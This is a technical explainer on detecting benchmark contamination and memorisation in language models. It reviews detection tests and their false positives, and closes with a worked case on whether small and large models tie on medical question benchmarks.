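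Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used puzzles that a computer can alter automatically. Each puzzle has several characters who are either knights, who always tell the truth, or knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out from their statements which are which. The researchers trained two models on puzzles of this kind and calculated a memorisation score:

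memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a change)

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 60 of those 90 after one statement in each is changed. Its score is 0.9 × (1 − 60 ÷ 90) = 0.3. A model that memorised nothing can also get a positive score, because it will miss some altered puzzles by chance. If it has an 80% chance of solving each version independently, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The score is therefore more informative when compared with the model's score on puzzles it has never seen.

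Both models had higher scores on the puzzles they had trained on, and changing the logic usually produced higher scores than changing the wording. Scores on the eight-character training puzzles reached about 0.5. Llama 3 8B generally had higher scores than GPT-4o mini, which the researchers consider more capable. But they trained Llama for up to 50 passes and GPT-4o mini for only five, so Llama also had far more opportunity to memorise.

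The models got better at new puzzles as they memorised more of the training ones. Training on puzzles with a given number of characters also usually improved accuracy on puzzles with more or fewer characters. A model can therefore have real skill even if its accuracy drops on altered questions, so a researcher should look at the remaining accuracy as well as the size of the drop.

Some alterations introduce a new difficulty. When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, accuracy fell almost to zero and Llama's memorisation score rose to about 0.8. The models probably failed to follow the question because they kept using the words' ordinary meanings, which isn't evidence that they had memorised that particular puzzle.

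### "None of the other answers"

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". A model that has memorised the text of the correct option can no longer find it. The researchers made this change to 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from a private Spanish university entrance exam, which was unlikely to have leaked. The table gives results for the English versions:

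| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered | Private exam, original | Private exam, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64% | 26% | 66% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 30% | 75% | 41% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68% | 29% | 69% | 37% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 73% | 16% | 73% | 19% |

The larger model in each family lost more points. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B fell by 38 points and the 70B model by 48. They fell by 29 and 34 points on the private exam, so most of the fall on MMLU would probably have happened without a leak. The extra 9 and 14 points may reflect memorisation, although the two tests also differ in subject and difficulty.

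Mixtral 8x22B's altered scores are below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. A model that had only lost access to a memorised answer would guess, so Mixtral must have been avoiding the new option, "none of the others". Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn during training that this option is usually wrong. A small and a large model could differ in how strongly they avoid it, and their scores could then drop by different amounts for reasons that have little to do with the benchmark. Adding the same option to questions where it is not the correct answer would help to measure this tendency.

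In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), the same researchers conclude that a model's size does not reliably predict how much accuracy it loses, and that recent models trained to reason lose much less.

### Questions written after training

Neither model could have memorised a question written after both had finished all their training, including any final training on problems. A new question can still resemble an old one, since people who set exams reuse ideas.

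New exams also vary in difficulty from year to year. Balunović and colleagues used human results to correct for this when they compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They treated scores from the two years as equivalent if each beat the same share of that year's contestants. Many models did better on the 2024 exam than their 2025 scores predicted, often by 10% to 20%. For QwQ-32B-Preview, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the excess was about 40%. The older exam had been public for longer, so leaked problems are a likely cause.

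The main weakness of recent contests is that they have few problems. To reduce the risk of leaks, *USA* (2026) uses the 2025 AIME, which has 30 problems, and the February 2026 Harvard–MIT tournament, which has 33. If the invented models at the start of this section had attempted 30 original and 30 new problems, the interval for the 15-point difference between their drops in accuracy would run from about −11 to 41. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 820 problems in each set, or 27 years of AIME exams. Combining several contests narrows the interval by adding problems.

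VibeThinker-3B and DeepSeek V3.2 would need to be compared on problems from contests held after June 2026. If they still scored about the same on a large set of these problems, with the same prompts and limits, memorised answers could not explain the tie. If VibeThinker-3B fell well behind, further tests would be needed to show whether it had memorised the older problems or had only been trained on similar ones.

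## Testing whether a model remembers a particular question

If a model does worse on new questions than on old ones, it may have stored the old ones or only practised on similar material. Several tests look for the stored question itself. They need different kinds of access, from the full training data down to nothing more than the model's written answers:

| Test | What it needs | Positive result | Common cause of a false positive |
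|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | The training data | The question's wording appears in the data | A stock phrase |
| Loss and Min-K% | Token probabilities | The model finds the wording unusually predictable | Wording that any model could predict |
| Large model relative to small | Token probabilities from both | The large model's advantage is bigger than on new questions | Text that needs knowledge only the large model has |
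| CoDeC | Token probabilities | Seeing other benchmark questions lowers the model's confidence | Training on related data, or a very varied benchmark |
| Truncated question | Written output | The model supplies the missing words | Missing words that follow from the rest |
| CDD | Written output | Repeated attempts are almost identical | A question with one natural answer |
| Higher temperature | Written output and control of sampling | Accuracy collapses | A weak model that makes more slips when sampling is more random |

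Most of these tests are more sensitive on large models than on small ones, so if a large model tests positive and a small one tests negative, the small one may still have been trained on the benchmark.

### Searching the training data

A researcher can take a string of words from each question and count how often it occurs in the training data. This works only if the developer has published the data, as the makers of OLMo 2 have.

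Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, searched that data for strings from the middle of MATH-500 problems. A 15-word string appeared for 183 of the 346 problems that were long enough (53%), with a median of three occurrences. A 25-word string, which is very unlikely to match by chance, appeared for 77 of 219 (35%). Models in the planted MATH experiment needed about 100 copies before they could write out memorised solutions, so three copies may raise a score only slightly.

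Shorter strings can match by accident. In the same data, Anand counted 6,519 uses of the stock ending "Express your answer as a common fraction." Even a real match may contain the question without its answer.

A search can also miss leaks. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions of a question can stay in the training data after developers remove its exact text.

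If a developer trained a small and a large model on the same data, searching that data for a question gives the same result for both. The search can show that both models had the chance to learn the question, but not which of them remembers it.

### Tests that use token probabilities

With some models, researchers can see the probability the model assigns to each token in a question and use it to test for memorisation. The loss test averages the negative log probabilities of all the tokens, and an unusually low average counts as a sign of memorisation. Min-K% averages the log probabilities of only the least probable tokens, usually the bottom 20%. A model that has memorised a text should assign fairly high probabilities even to these. Min-K%++ refines this by also taking into account how probable the alternative tokens were at each position.

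Researchers grade such tests by AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen leaked question looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unleaked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Wei and colleagues ran the tests on their *Hubble* models, which had trained on a known number of copies of MMLU questions. These are the AUCs for the models trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Copies | Loss, 1 billion parameters | Loss, 8 billion parameters | Min-K%++, 1 billion | Min-K%++, 8 billion |
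|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The researchers also ran the loss test on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on none of the planted questions. Its AUCs for the same groups of questions ranged from 0.46 to 0.51, so the 0.53 for questions planted once is barely distinguishable from noise.

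At 16 copies, the loss test works fairly well on the large model and hardly at all on the small one. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of unleaked questions will flag about 45% of the leaked questions in the large model and 8% in the small one. Someone who saw only those results might conclude that the benchmark had leaked only to the large model, although both models had trained on the same 16 copies.

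Part of this difference is real, because the larger model remembers more of the text. But a model can remember that the answer is C without assigning the question's wording an especially high probability, so a negative result for the small model does not show that it worked out its answers. To interpret the result, a researcher would need to know how the test performs on models of that size that saw the questions a known number of times in training, and few models other than *Hubble* make this possible.

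False positives often arise when the texts being compared differ in more than whether the model was trained on them. One earlier dataset for evaluating these tests used Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's training cutoff. Wei and colleagues note that clues such as dates were enough to tell the two groups apart, whether or not a model had memorised anything. Old and new benchmark questions could differ in similar ways.

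#### Using one model as a reference for the other

A question may be predictable simply because it is plainly written. A second model can help to correct for this:

relative score = log *P*(text | large model) − log *P*(text | small model)

Larger models predict almost all text better, so the researcher should subtract the average relative score on new questions of the same kind from the question's relative score. If a clear advantage remains, the large model may have memorised the text, or it may just have learned more about the subject, for example if the question is full of drug names.

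This comparison detects when one model remembers a question better than the other, so it is poorly suited to testing whether similar scores arise because both remember it. If both do, both assign the question a high probability and the difference can disappear. A reference model from another developer would be better, provided its training data did not contain the benchmark.

#### Adding other questions from the benchmark

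*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* proposes a test called CoDeC. It measures a model's confidence in the text of a question, with and without one or more other questions from the same benchmark placed before it. These examples usually raise the model's confidence if the benchmark is unfamiliar, because they reveal its style and format. They help little if the model has already learned the benchmark, and may disrupt what it has memorised. The score is the share of questions for which adding the examples lowers confidence.

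The paper treats CoDeC scores above 80% as a warning. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60% because they resemble the training data or because their items have little in common. About 100 questions are enough for a stable score. Across models with 410 million to 56 billion parameters, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.785 for Min-K%.

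That result is about whole datasets, and CoDeC may mostly detect familiarity with a kind of text. Training a model on some MMLU questions also gave it a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions it had not seen. In OLMo 7B, scores for the training datasets rose sharply within the first 2% of training, before the model could have read most of their contents. A high score is therefore a reason to suspect either leaked questions or training on the test task. The paper suggests that, of two models with similar accuracy, the one with the lower score will generalise better. If so, CoDeC would be useful for comparing such models, even though it cannot identify memorised questions.

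### Tests that need only written output

#### Completing a truncated question

A researcher can give a model the first part of a question and see whether it writes the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly from their first 60%, and 39.2% from their first 40%. (A version for multiple-choice tests hides an answer option instead.)

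*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports similar accuracy for two models of different sizes on truncated questions. Given only the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 58.0% correctly and the larger Qwen2.5-32B answered 60.0%. On the 2025 AIME they scored 0% and 3.3%, and the paper attributes the contrast to contamination. The contrast is weaker evidence that both models recall MATH-500 than it seems, because AIME problems are much harder and both models would do worse on them anyway. Anand also found that cutting MATH-500 problems at 80% removes eight words or fewer in 73% of cases, and a capable model may be able to solve many of those problems without the missing words.

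Anand tested seven models to see how often the completion test wrongly flags a problem as memorised. The controls were 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, although three of the models might have seen the 2025 ones. Anand used two criteria, an exact match and a score of at least 0.75 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. When the prompt contained 60% of a problem, no model completed a control problem exactly, but the ROUGE-L criterion flagged 2.1% of them. When it contained 80%, even exact matching flagged 8.6%, often because only a short request such as "Find m+n." remained.

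Short remainders caused most of the doubtful results on MATH-500 as well. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given 60% of each problem, the looser criterion flagged 31.5% of problems with eight or fewer words missing and 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing. Anand therefore recommends leaving out at least 15 words and testing models from other families on the same problem. If those models can also complete it, the missing words are probably predictable.

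After this correction, the test flagged 5.8% of MATH-500 problems for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 11.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The comparison models have to come from other families, because using the smaller Qwen model to correct the larger one's result would remove the problems that both have memorised.

Further training can hide a leak from this test. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a larger reasoning model's solutions. It completed 2.6% of the problems exactly, compared with 54.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It may have forgotten the problems, or it may be unable to reproduce them but still benefit somewhat from having seen them. Many small models that rival large ones were distilled in this way, so a negative result for them is weak evidence against a leak.

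#### Checking whether repeated answers are the same

A model that has memorised a solution should keep giving it, even when it chooses words partly at random. CDD (contamination detection via output distribution) tests for this. The model answers the question once with its most probable tokens, then 50 more times with some randomness. CDD compares the first 100 tokens of each answer and counts how many of the 50 differ from the first answer by no more than about 5%. If the count is high, the test flags the question as memorised.

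Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested CDD on Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters after training them on leaked questions. Half the test questions had leaked, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the largest model, CDD was right more than 55% of the time in only 7 of 27 conditions, compared with 26 for a version of the loss test and 25 for Min-K%. In one condition, Sela trained all the parameters for three passes over ten copies of each MATH problem, and CDD was right 51% of the time, compared with 99% for Min-K%.

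CDD's accuracy also depended on model size when the leak was the same. With heavy training on GSM8K questions, CDD was right 64.0% of the time for the 70-million-parameter model, 76.5% for the 160-million and 92.5% for the 410-million. With much lighter training, it did no better than chance for any of the three.

These negative results may be right about memorisation, because the models' answers still varied from one attempt to the next. But it would be wrong to conclude from them that no questions leaked.

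#### Raising the temperature

Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it follows its own probabilities. Between two candidate tokens, a temperature of *τ* changes the odds to:

odds at temperature *τ* = (odds at temperature 1)^(1 ÷ *τ*)

Suppose a model gives each token of a memorised solution a 99% probability and a single alternative the other 1%. At temperature 0 it recites a 400-token solution every time. At temperature 0.5 the odds at each step rise from 99 to 1 to 9,801 to 1, and it recites the whole solution about 96% of the time. At temperature 1 it does so 1.8% of the time. A model that is solving the problem can often recover after an unusual word, but one that is reciting may be unable to continue correctly.

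Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in their models with planted copies of MATH. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of about 2 in models with ten copies or fewer, and by a factor of up to 40 in models with many copies. The drop was largest on problems with long solutions. In the largest model with 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% on problems with solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on those with solutions of about 400 tokens.

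The largest of these models had 344 million parameters and little mathematical ability, so the factors of 2 and 40 are not reliable estimates for modern models. A small model may also lose more accuracy than a large one at a higher temperature because it is less certain at each step, even if it has memorised nothing. A fair test would compare each model's fall in accuracy on the benchmark with its fall on new questions of similar difficulty and length. Raising the temperature is unlikely to reveal a memorised multiple-choice answer, because the answer may be a single token.

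### Reasoning models

The small models that now match large ones are often reasoning models, and most of these tests work poorly on them. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with step-by-step solutions from a stronger model.

They first leaked the questions while teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason. The contaminated model averaged 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for a version trained without the leaked questions. At this stage the tests could still detect the leak, with an AUC of 0.75 for the loss test and 0.89 for LiRA, which uses a reference model. The researchers then gave both versions brief reinforcement learning on other problems. The AUCs fell to 0.61 and 0.80, but the contaminated version still scored 5.0 points higher. With more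 reinforcement learning, the loss test and Min-K% performed close to chance. The researchers attribute this to clipping, a common setting that limits how much each update can change the model. Without clipping, the loss test worked almost as well as before.

They also trained finished reasoning models on the leaked questions as a last step:

| Model | Average score before | Average score after | AUC of loss test | AUC of LiRA |
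|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4% | 57.1% | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.8% | 69.2% | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.4% | 60.1% | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 42.5% | 47.3% | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points, but the tests did little better than guessing. One reason is that the tester does not have the reasoning text used in training, and the models write different reasoning each time. The models' confidence also rose about as much on the half of the questions that the researchers had kept out of training as on the leaked half. Some of the gain may therefore have come from practice with that type of question, as in training on the test task.

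The two Qwen models allow a rare comparison between sizes. The leak widened the gap between them from 5.4 points to 12.1, which is consistent with the experiments on planted questions in much smaller models. This is only one pair, and the models may have responded differently to the training for reasons other than size.

VibeThinker-3B went through distillation and then reinforcement learning, the same order as in the first experiment. A negative result from these tests would be only weak evidence that it does not remember the questions. Its performance on new contests would be more informative.

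### Comparing the two models' answers

If two models recall the same leaked answers, they should get the same questions right. But they will agree on many questions anyway. If their accuracies are *S* and *L* and their results are independent, the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong should be:

*SL* + (1 − *S*)(1 − *L*)

If their results were independent, the invented models that scored 80% and 81% on 500 questions would both be right or both be wrong on about 69% of them. They agreed in this way on 455, or 91%. The excess could arise without shared recall, because some questions are easier than others. Suppose two models each solve 98% of the easiest 70% of questions and 38% of the rest. Both score 80%, and they agree on 83% of the questions even if their results are independent at each level of difficulty. Any further agreement could come from finer differences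 in difficulty or from similar training.

Mistakes are more revealing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models err together. If their error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then:

share both get wrong = *e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ* × √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

The share of questions that both models miss cannot exceed the smaller of their error rates. The invented models have error rates of 20% and 19%, so they could both miss at most 19% of the questions, and would both miss 3.8% if their errors were independent. They both missed 15%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71 between their errors.

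If the answer key is correct, neither model reproduced it from memory on those 75 questions. Shared mistakes therefore limit how much of the benchmark both models could have recalled. They are not a sign of a leak, even when the models choose the same wrong option.

#### Agreement on the same wrong answer

If two models both get a four-option question wrong and choose at random among the wrong options, they will pick the same one a third of the time. Real models match far more often because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 80% of the mistakes and the other two attract 10% each, models that choose independently will match 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²).

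*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so if the models had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%.

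*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both missed a question, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate or shared characteristics. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. This suggests a common origin or common training material. A leaked key with correct answers could not have caused the agreement, because both models would then have chosen the right option.

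Models from the same family also tend to make the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues used the internal states of 15 models to judge whether claims were true, and found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. A small model distilled from a large one might share even more of its mistakes. The natural baseline for agreement between a small and a large model is therefore how often similar pairs agree on new questions, rather than how often they would agree by chance.

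#### Reproducing a wrong answer key

The exception is a question whose official answer is wrong, because a model that has memorised the key will repeat the error.

A calculation shows how much stronger this evidence is. Suppose that a model without a stored answer solves 80% of four-option questions and spreads its mistakes evenly, so that it picks any given wrong option 6.7% of the time. A model that has memorised the key always gives the official answer. The likelihood ratios for recall are:

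official answer correct: 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25

official answer wrong: 1 ÷ 0.067 ≈ 15

One match with a wrong answer key gives about as much evidence of memorisation as twelve matches with a correct one. If the wrong official answer attracts 80% of errors, the likelihood ratio for that match falls to about 6.

When both models match the same wrong key, the combined ratio is between 15 and 225 because capable models make correlated errors. If their mistakes were independent, the two ratios would multiply to 225. If they always made the same mistakes, the second match would add no evidence and the ratio would stay at 15.

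With enough wrong keys, a researcher can estimate recall for each model. If *m* is the share of wrong official answers that a model repeats and *g* is the share it would repeat without having seen them, then:

*r* = (*m* − *g*) ÷ (1 − *g*)

Suppose a benchmark has 32 wrong keys, and the small model repeats 10 of them and the large one 18. If *g*, the chance of matching a wrong key by accident, is 6.7% for both, the small model recalls about 26% of the answers and the large one about 53%. These figures are easier to compare than results from a loss test or CDD because they measure recalled answers rather than familiar wording. The researcher still has to estimate *g* for each model, since a weaker model makes more mistakes and will match more wrong keys by accident.

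An error in the answer key may also come from a textbook or website in both models' training data, so repeating it does not show that the benchmark leaked. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, which proposes correcting labels as a test of memorisation, describes the result as evidence rather than proof. The result can put an upper limit on how many of the published labels a model has memorised, but the model may have memorised the correct usage from elsewhere.

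Benchmark makers can avoid this uncertainty by planting wrong answers themselves. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added an unusual phrase to some questions, such as an instruction to trust one's intuition, and assigned each phrase a randomly chosen answer. In one demonstration with a single phrase, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave the planted answer 9.2% of the time before training on the test and 97.5% after one pass through it.

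Because the planted answers are random, the chance of a false accusation is easy to calculate. The test checks whether the model's most frequent answer to each phrase is the planted one. With ten options, an uncontaminated model has a 1 in 10 chance of matching the planted answer for one phrase, and a 1 in 100 million chance of matching all eight in a set. These odds are the same for a model of any size, a guarantee the other tests lack. A contaminated model can still pass if it did not learn the leaked questions well enough, and the method does not work for benchmarks that are already public.

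## A worked case from medical examinations

Nananukul and Kejriwal describe their comparison of small and large models in enough detail that a reader can apply many of these checks to it. In September 2026 they ran fourteen models on 3,076 medical questions. Twelve of the models form six pairs, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same company. The other two are open models of known size, which the researchers added because OpenAI and Alibaba have not disclosed the sizes of the larger models in their pairs.

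The questions come from four benchmarks. Most questions in MedQA-USMLE (1,273 questions) and MedBullets (303) describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step in treatment. MedMCQA (1,000) uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, most of which test a single fact. In PubMedQA (500), the model reads part of a medical study's abstract and answers the study's research question with yes, no or maybe.

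The researchers used three settings:

1. The model sees the question and its answer choices, and picks one.
2. The model sees only the question and writes its own answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judges whether it means the same as the official one.
3. The model sees only the choices and tries to reconstruct the question. Claude Sonnet 5 judges whether the result tests the same thing as the original.

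They used only the first setting for PubMedQA. Its choices are always yes, no and maybe, so they give no clue to the question and hiding them changes little.

### The size gap on each benchmark

With the choices shown, the larger models led by 8.7 points on average across all the questions. The gap varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Smaller models | Larger models | Size gap | Questions that only some models solved | Size gap on those questions |
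|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE | 83.6% | 92.4% | 8.8 | 593 of 1,273 | 18.9 |
| MedMCQA | 70.9% | 81.7% | 10.8 | 557 of 1,000 | 19.3 |
| MedBullets | 71.3% | 84.7% | 13.4 | 199 of 303 | 20.4 |
| PubMedQA | 77.2% | 78.5% | 1.3 | 172 of 500 | 3.9 |

The last column leaves out questions that all twelve paired models solved or all twelve missed. The gap on the three exam benchmarks is then 19 to 20 points, so their overall gaps differ mainly because some have more easy questions than others. On PubMedQA, the gap is still under 4 points. The models solved only about 60% of the 172 remaining PubMedQA questions on average, which left plenty of room for a wider gap.

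Meta's two models show the contrast most clearly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5% on MedQA-USMLE, and Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, scored 89.9%. On PubMedQA, they scored 77.8% and 80.8%. Someone who saw only the PubMedQA scores might suspect that both models had memorised the test.

### The near-tie on PubMedQA

With 500 questions, the difference between two models' total scores has a margin of error of about 5 points, so no single pair is good evidence of a tie. For Meta's pair, for example, the interval runs from about −2 to 8 points. The six pairs together give better evidence, because the 90% interval for their average gap is about −0.2 to 2.9 points, which is within a margin of 3 points. That interval should probably be somewhat wider, because the calculation reflects only the variation between pairs, and all six pairs answered the same questions.

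Shared recall is a poor explanation for the near-tie. Suppose that the gap on PubMedQA would be 8.8 points without a leak, as on MedQA-USMLE. If both sizes recalled the same share *r* of the answers, the earlier formula gives:

(1 − *r*) × 8.8 = 1.3, so *r* ≈ 0.85

Every model would then score at least 85%, but the best scored 81.6%. Memorisation could still produce the near-tie if the smaller models remembered about 25% of the answers and the larger models remembered none. For that to happen, leaks would have to favour the smaller model in most of the six companies, although larger models usually recall more.

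The models could also have learned the answers without seeing the benchmark. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes its questions from published articles whose titles are questions, and removes the conclusion from each abstract. Any model trained on the full abstracts has been trained on those conclusions. Two medical students labelled the questions, one with the conclusion and one without it, and settled disagreements by discussion. The student who saw the conclusions matched the final labels 90.4% of the time, and the other 78.0%. The models scored between 74.8% and 81.6%, about as well as the student who had not seen the conclusions.

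A more likely explanation is that the abstract supplies the facts, so the larger models benefit less from knowing more. *MedLLM* (2026) classes PubMedQA as a test based on supplied text, and MedQA and MedMCQA as tests of recalled knowledge. Results in Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) fit this explanation. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 18.3 points on MedQA, but by only 7.4 on PubMedQA and 7.9 on EHRQA, which tests whether a model can find information in patient records.

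The answer key may also limit how far stronger models outscore weaker ones. Jin and colleagues labelled a question "maybe" when the paper found that the answer was yes under some conditions and no under others, and careful readers can disagree about when that applies. One question asks whether counting follicles in the ovary predicts the outcome of IVF better than age and a hormone level do. The official answer is "maybe", but all twelve models answered "yes". Disputed labels would have to affect most of the questions to cut the gap from 8.8 points to 1.3 on their own, so the supplied abstracts probably matter more.

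The top score on PubMedQA has hardly changed in three years. GPT-4 scored 81.2% in 2023, and Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, raised its score to 82.0% with better prompts. Nananukul and Kejriwal's best model scored 81.6%. The benchmark can even rank models in an implausible order. In Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), BioMistral, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 77.7% on PubMedQA, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.8%. On MedQA, BioMistral scored 51.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.6%.

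### Withholding the choices

On the three exam benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 82.3% with answer choices to 50.9% without them. The accuracy gap between large and small models grew in all six pairs, from an average of 10.1 points to 13.4. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that the multiple-choice format makes small models look closer to large ones than they are.

The gap between small and large models is wider in percentage points without the answer choices, but this does not mean that the models differ more in ability. With four options, blind guessing would shrink a gap of 13.4 points to 10.1, which is the gap the study found with the choices. The exact match is partly luck. Guessing alone would have raised the average score only to about 63%, and the models scored higher, so they must also have used the choices to rule out wrong answers or recognise the right one. On the ability scale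 from item response theory, the average scores of the two sizes differ by about 0.7 with the choices and 0.5 without them. The researchers also found that the gap did not widen when measured in odds.

The models also wrote much less without the answer choices. They used about 700 tokens per question, including the prompt, compared with 2,200 when the choices were shown. The drop was greatest for Qwen 3.5 9B in its reasoning mode, which went from about 5,700 tokens per question to 530. Qwen 3.7 Plus, the larger model in the pair, went from about 2,600 to 2,000. The accuracy gap between these two grew by about 8 points, compared with an average of 2.4 for the other five pairs, so some of the widening probably came from the smaller model reasoning less.

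The lower scores are not good evidence of memorisation, because writing an answer is harder than choosing one, and a model that had memorised the text of the correct option could still produce it.

### Reconstructing questions from their choices

The models reconstructed from 9.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 26.8% (Qwen 3.7 Plus) of the questions. The larger models reconstructed 7.2 percentage points more on average. When shown the answer choices, models scored 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest.

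If familiarity with some questions had narrowed the accuracy gap between larger and smaller models, the gap should be wider on unfamiliar questions. On the questions that each model could not reconstruct, the larger models averaged 86.1% and the smaller ones 76.0%. This gap of 10.1 points is the same as the gap on all the questions. On the questions they could reconstruct, the gap was 6.7 points. Familiarity may therefore narrow the gap on some questions, but there are too few of them to change the overall gap much. This comparison is approximate because each model reconstructed different questions.

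Leaked questions do not seem to account for the larger models' lead either. In every pair, the larger model was less likely to reconstruct the questions that only it had solved than questions in general, by 6.5 points on average. If it had solved them from memory, it should have been more likely to reconstruct them. But questions that the smaller model gets wrong tend to be hard, and hard questions may also be harder to reconstruct.

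Reconstruction is also a doubtful measure of memory. If the choices are scurvy, rickets, beriberi and pellagra, anyone who knows some medicine could guess that the question is about a vitamin deficiency, and might pick the right vitamin. Two reviewers, both runs of Claude Opus 5.5, examined 120 successful reconstructions and agreed that 89% of them could be inferred from the choices and textbook knowledge. Neither found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. However, the instructions were to write a short question with no invented patient details, so a model might have left out distinctive details even if it remembered them.

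Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore tried a version of the truncated-question test. They gave each model the first half of each of 180 questions and asked it to write the rest, with and without naming the benchmark the question came from. Naming the benchmark made almost no difference to how closely the completions matched the originals. Of 2,160 completions in each condition, 10 matched nearly word for word with the benchmark named and 4 without. This is evidence that the models had not memorised the questions' wording, but they could still have memorised the answers.

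Models probably score higher on the questions they can reconstruct because those questions are easier. When the researchers compared models on the same question, chance could explain any difference in accuracy between those that could reconstruct it and those that could not.

### The judge and the choice of models

All the results without answer choices and all the reconstructions depend on Claude Sonnet 5's judgement. It accepted 119 of 120 reworded questions and rejected all 156 deliberate mismatches. It agreed with Claude Opus 5.5 on 93.3% of less obvious pairs, but two models from the same developer may make the same mistakes. A veterinarian did the only human check and agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts on written answers. Nobody with medical training reviewed the reconstructions.

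The pairs also differ in more than size:

| Smaller and larger model | Gap on MedQA-USMLE | Gap on PubMedQA | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.4 | 3.0 | Released 11 months apart, and Luna's size is undisclosed |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro | 0.5 | −1.8 | Released together, with Flash designed for speed |
| Qwen 3.5 9B and Qwen 3.7 Plus | 2.8 | 0.8 | Different generations, and the larger model's size is undisclosed |
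| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | 22.4 | 3.0 | Different generations |
| Ministral 8B and Mistral Large 3 | 11.4 | 0.4 | Released in the same month |
| MedGemma 4B and 27B | 6.4 | 2.6 | Released together, but Google reports different scores |

The study treats GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus as their companies' flagships. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents Sol as the flagship and Luna as the cheapest of three sizes, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* identifies Qwen3.7-Max as Alibaba's preferred model for text. The gaps for these two companies could be wider with their strongest models.

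A fairer comparison includes only pairs of models released together, so it uses GPT-OSS 120B as OpenAI's larger model and drops the Qwen and Llama pairs. The average gap is then 5.9 points on MedQA-USMLE and about 1.2 on PubMedQA, so the near-tie does not depend on mismatched pairs.

The scores for Google's pair are the least reliable. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran both MedGemma models through another company's service and recorded 85.5% and 92.0% on MedQA-USMLE. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* gives 64.4% and 85.3%, a gap of 20.9 points instead of 6.4. The discrepancy between the two sources is far too large to be sampling error, and could come from the prompts or from how the service ran the models. With Google's figures, the average gap across the six pairs would be about 11 points.

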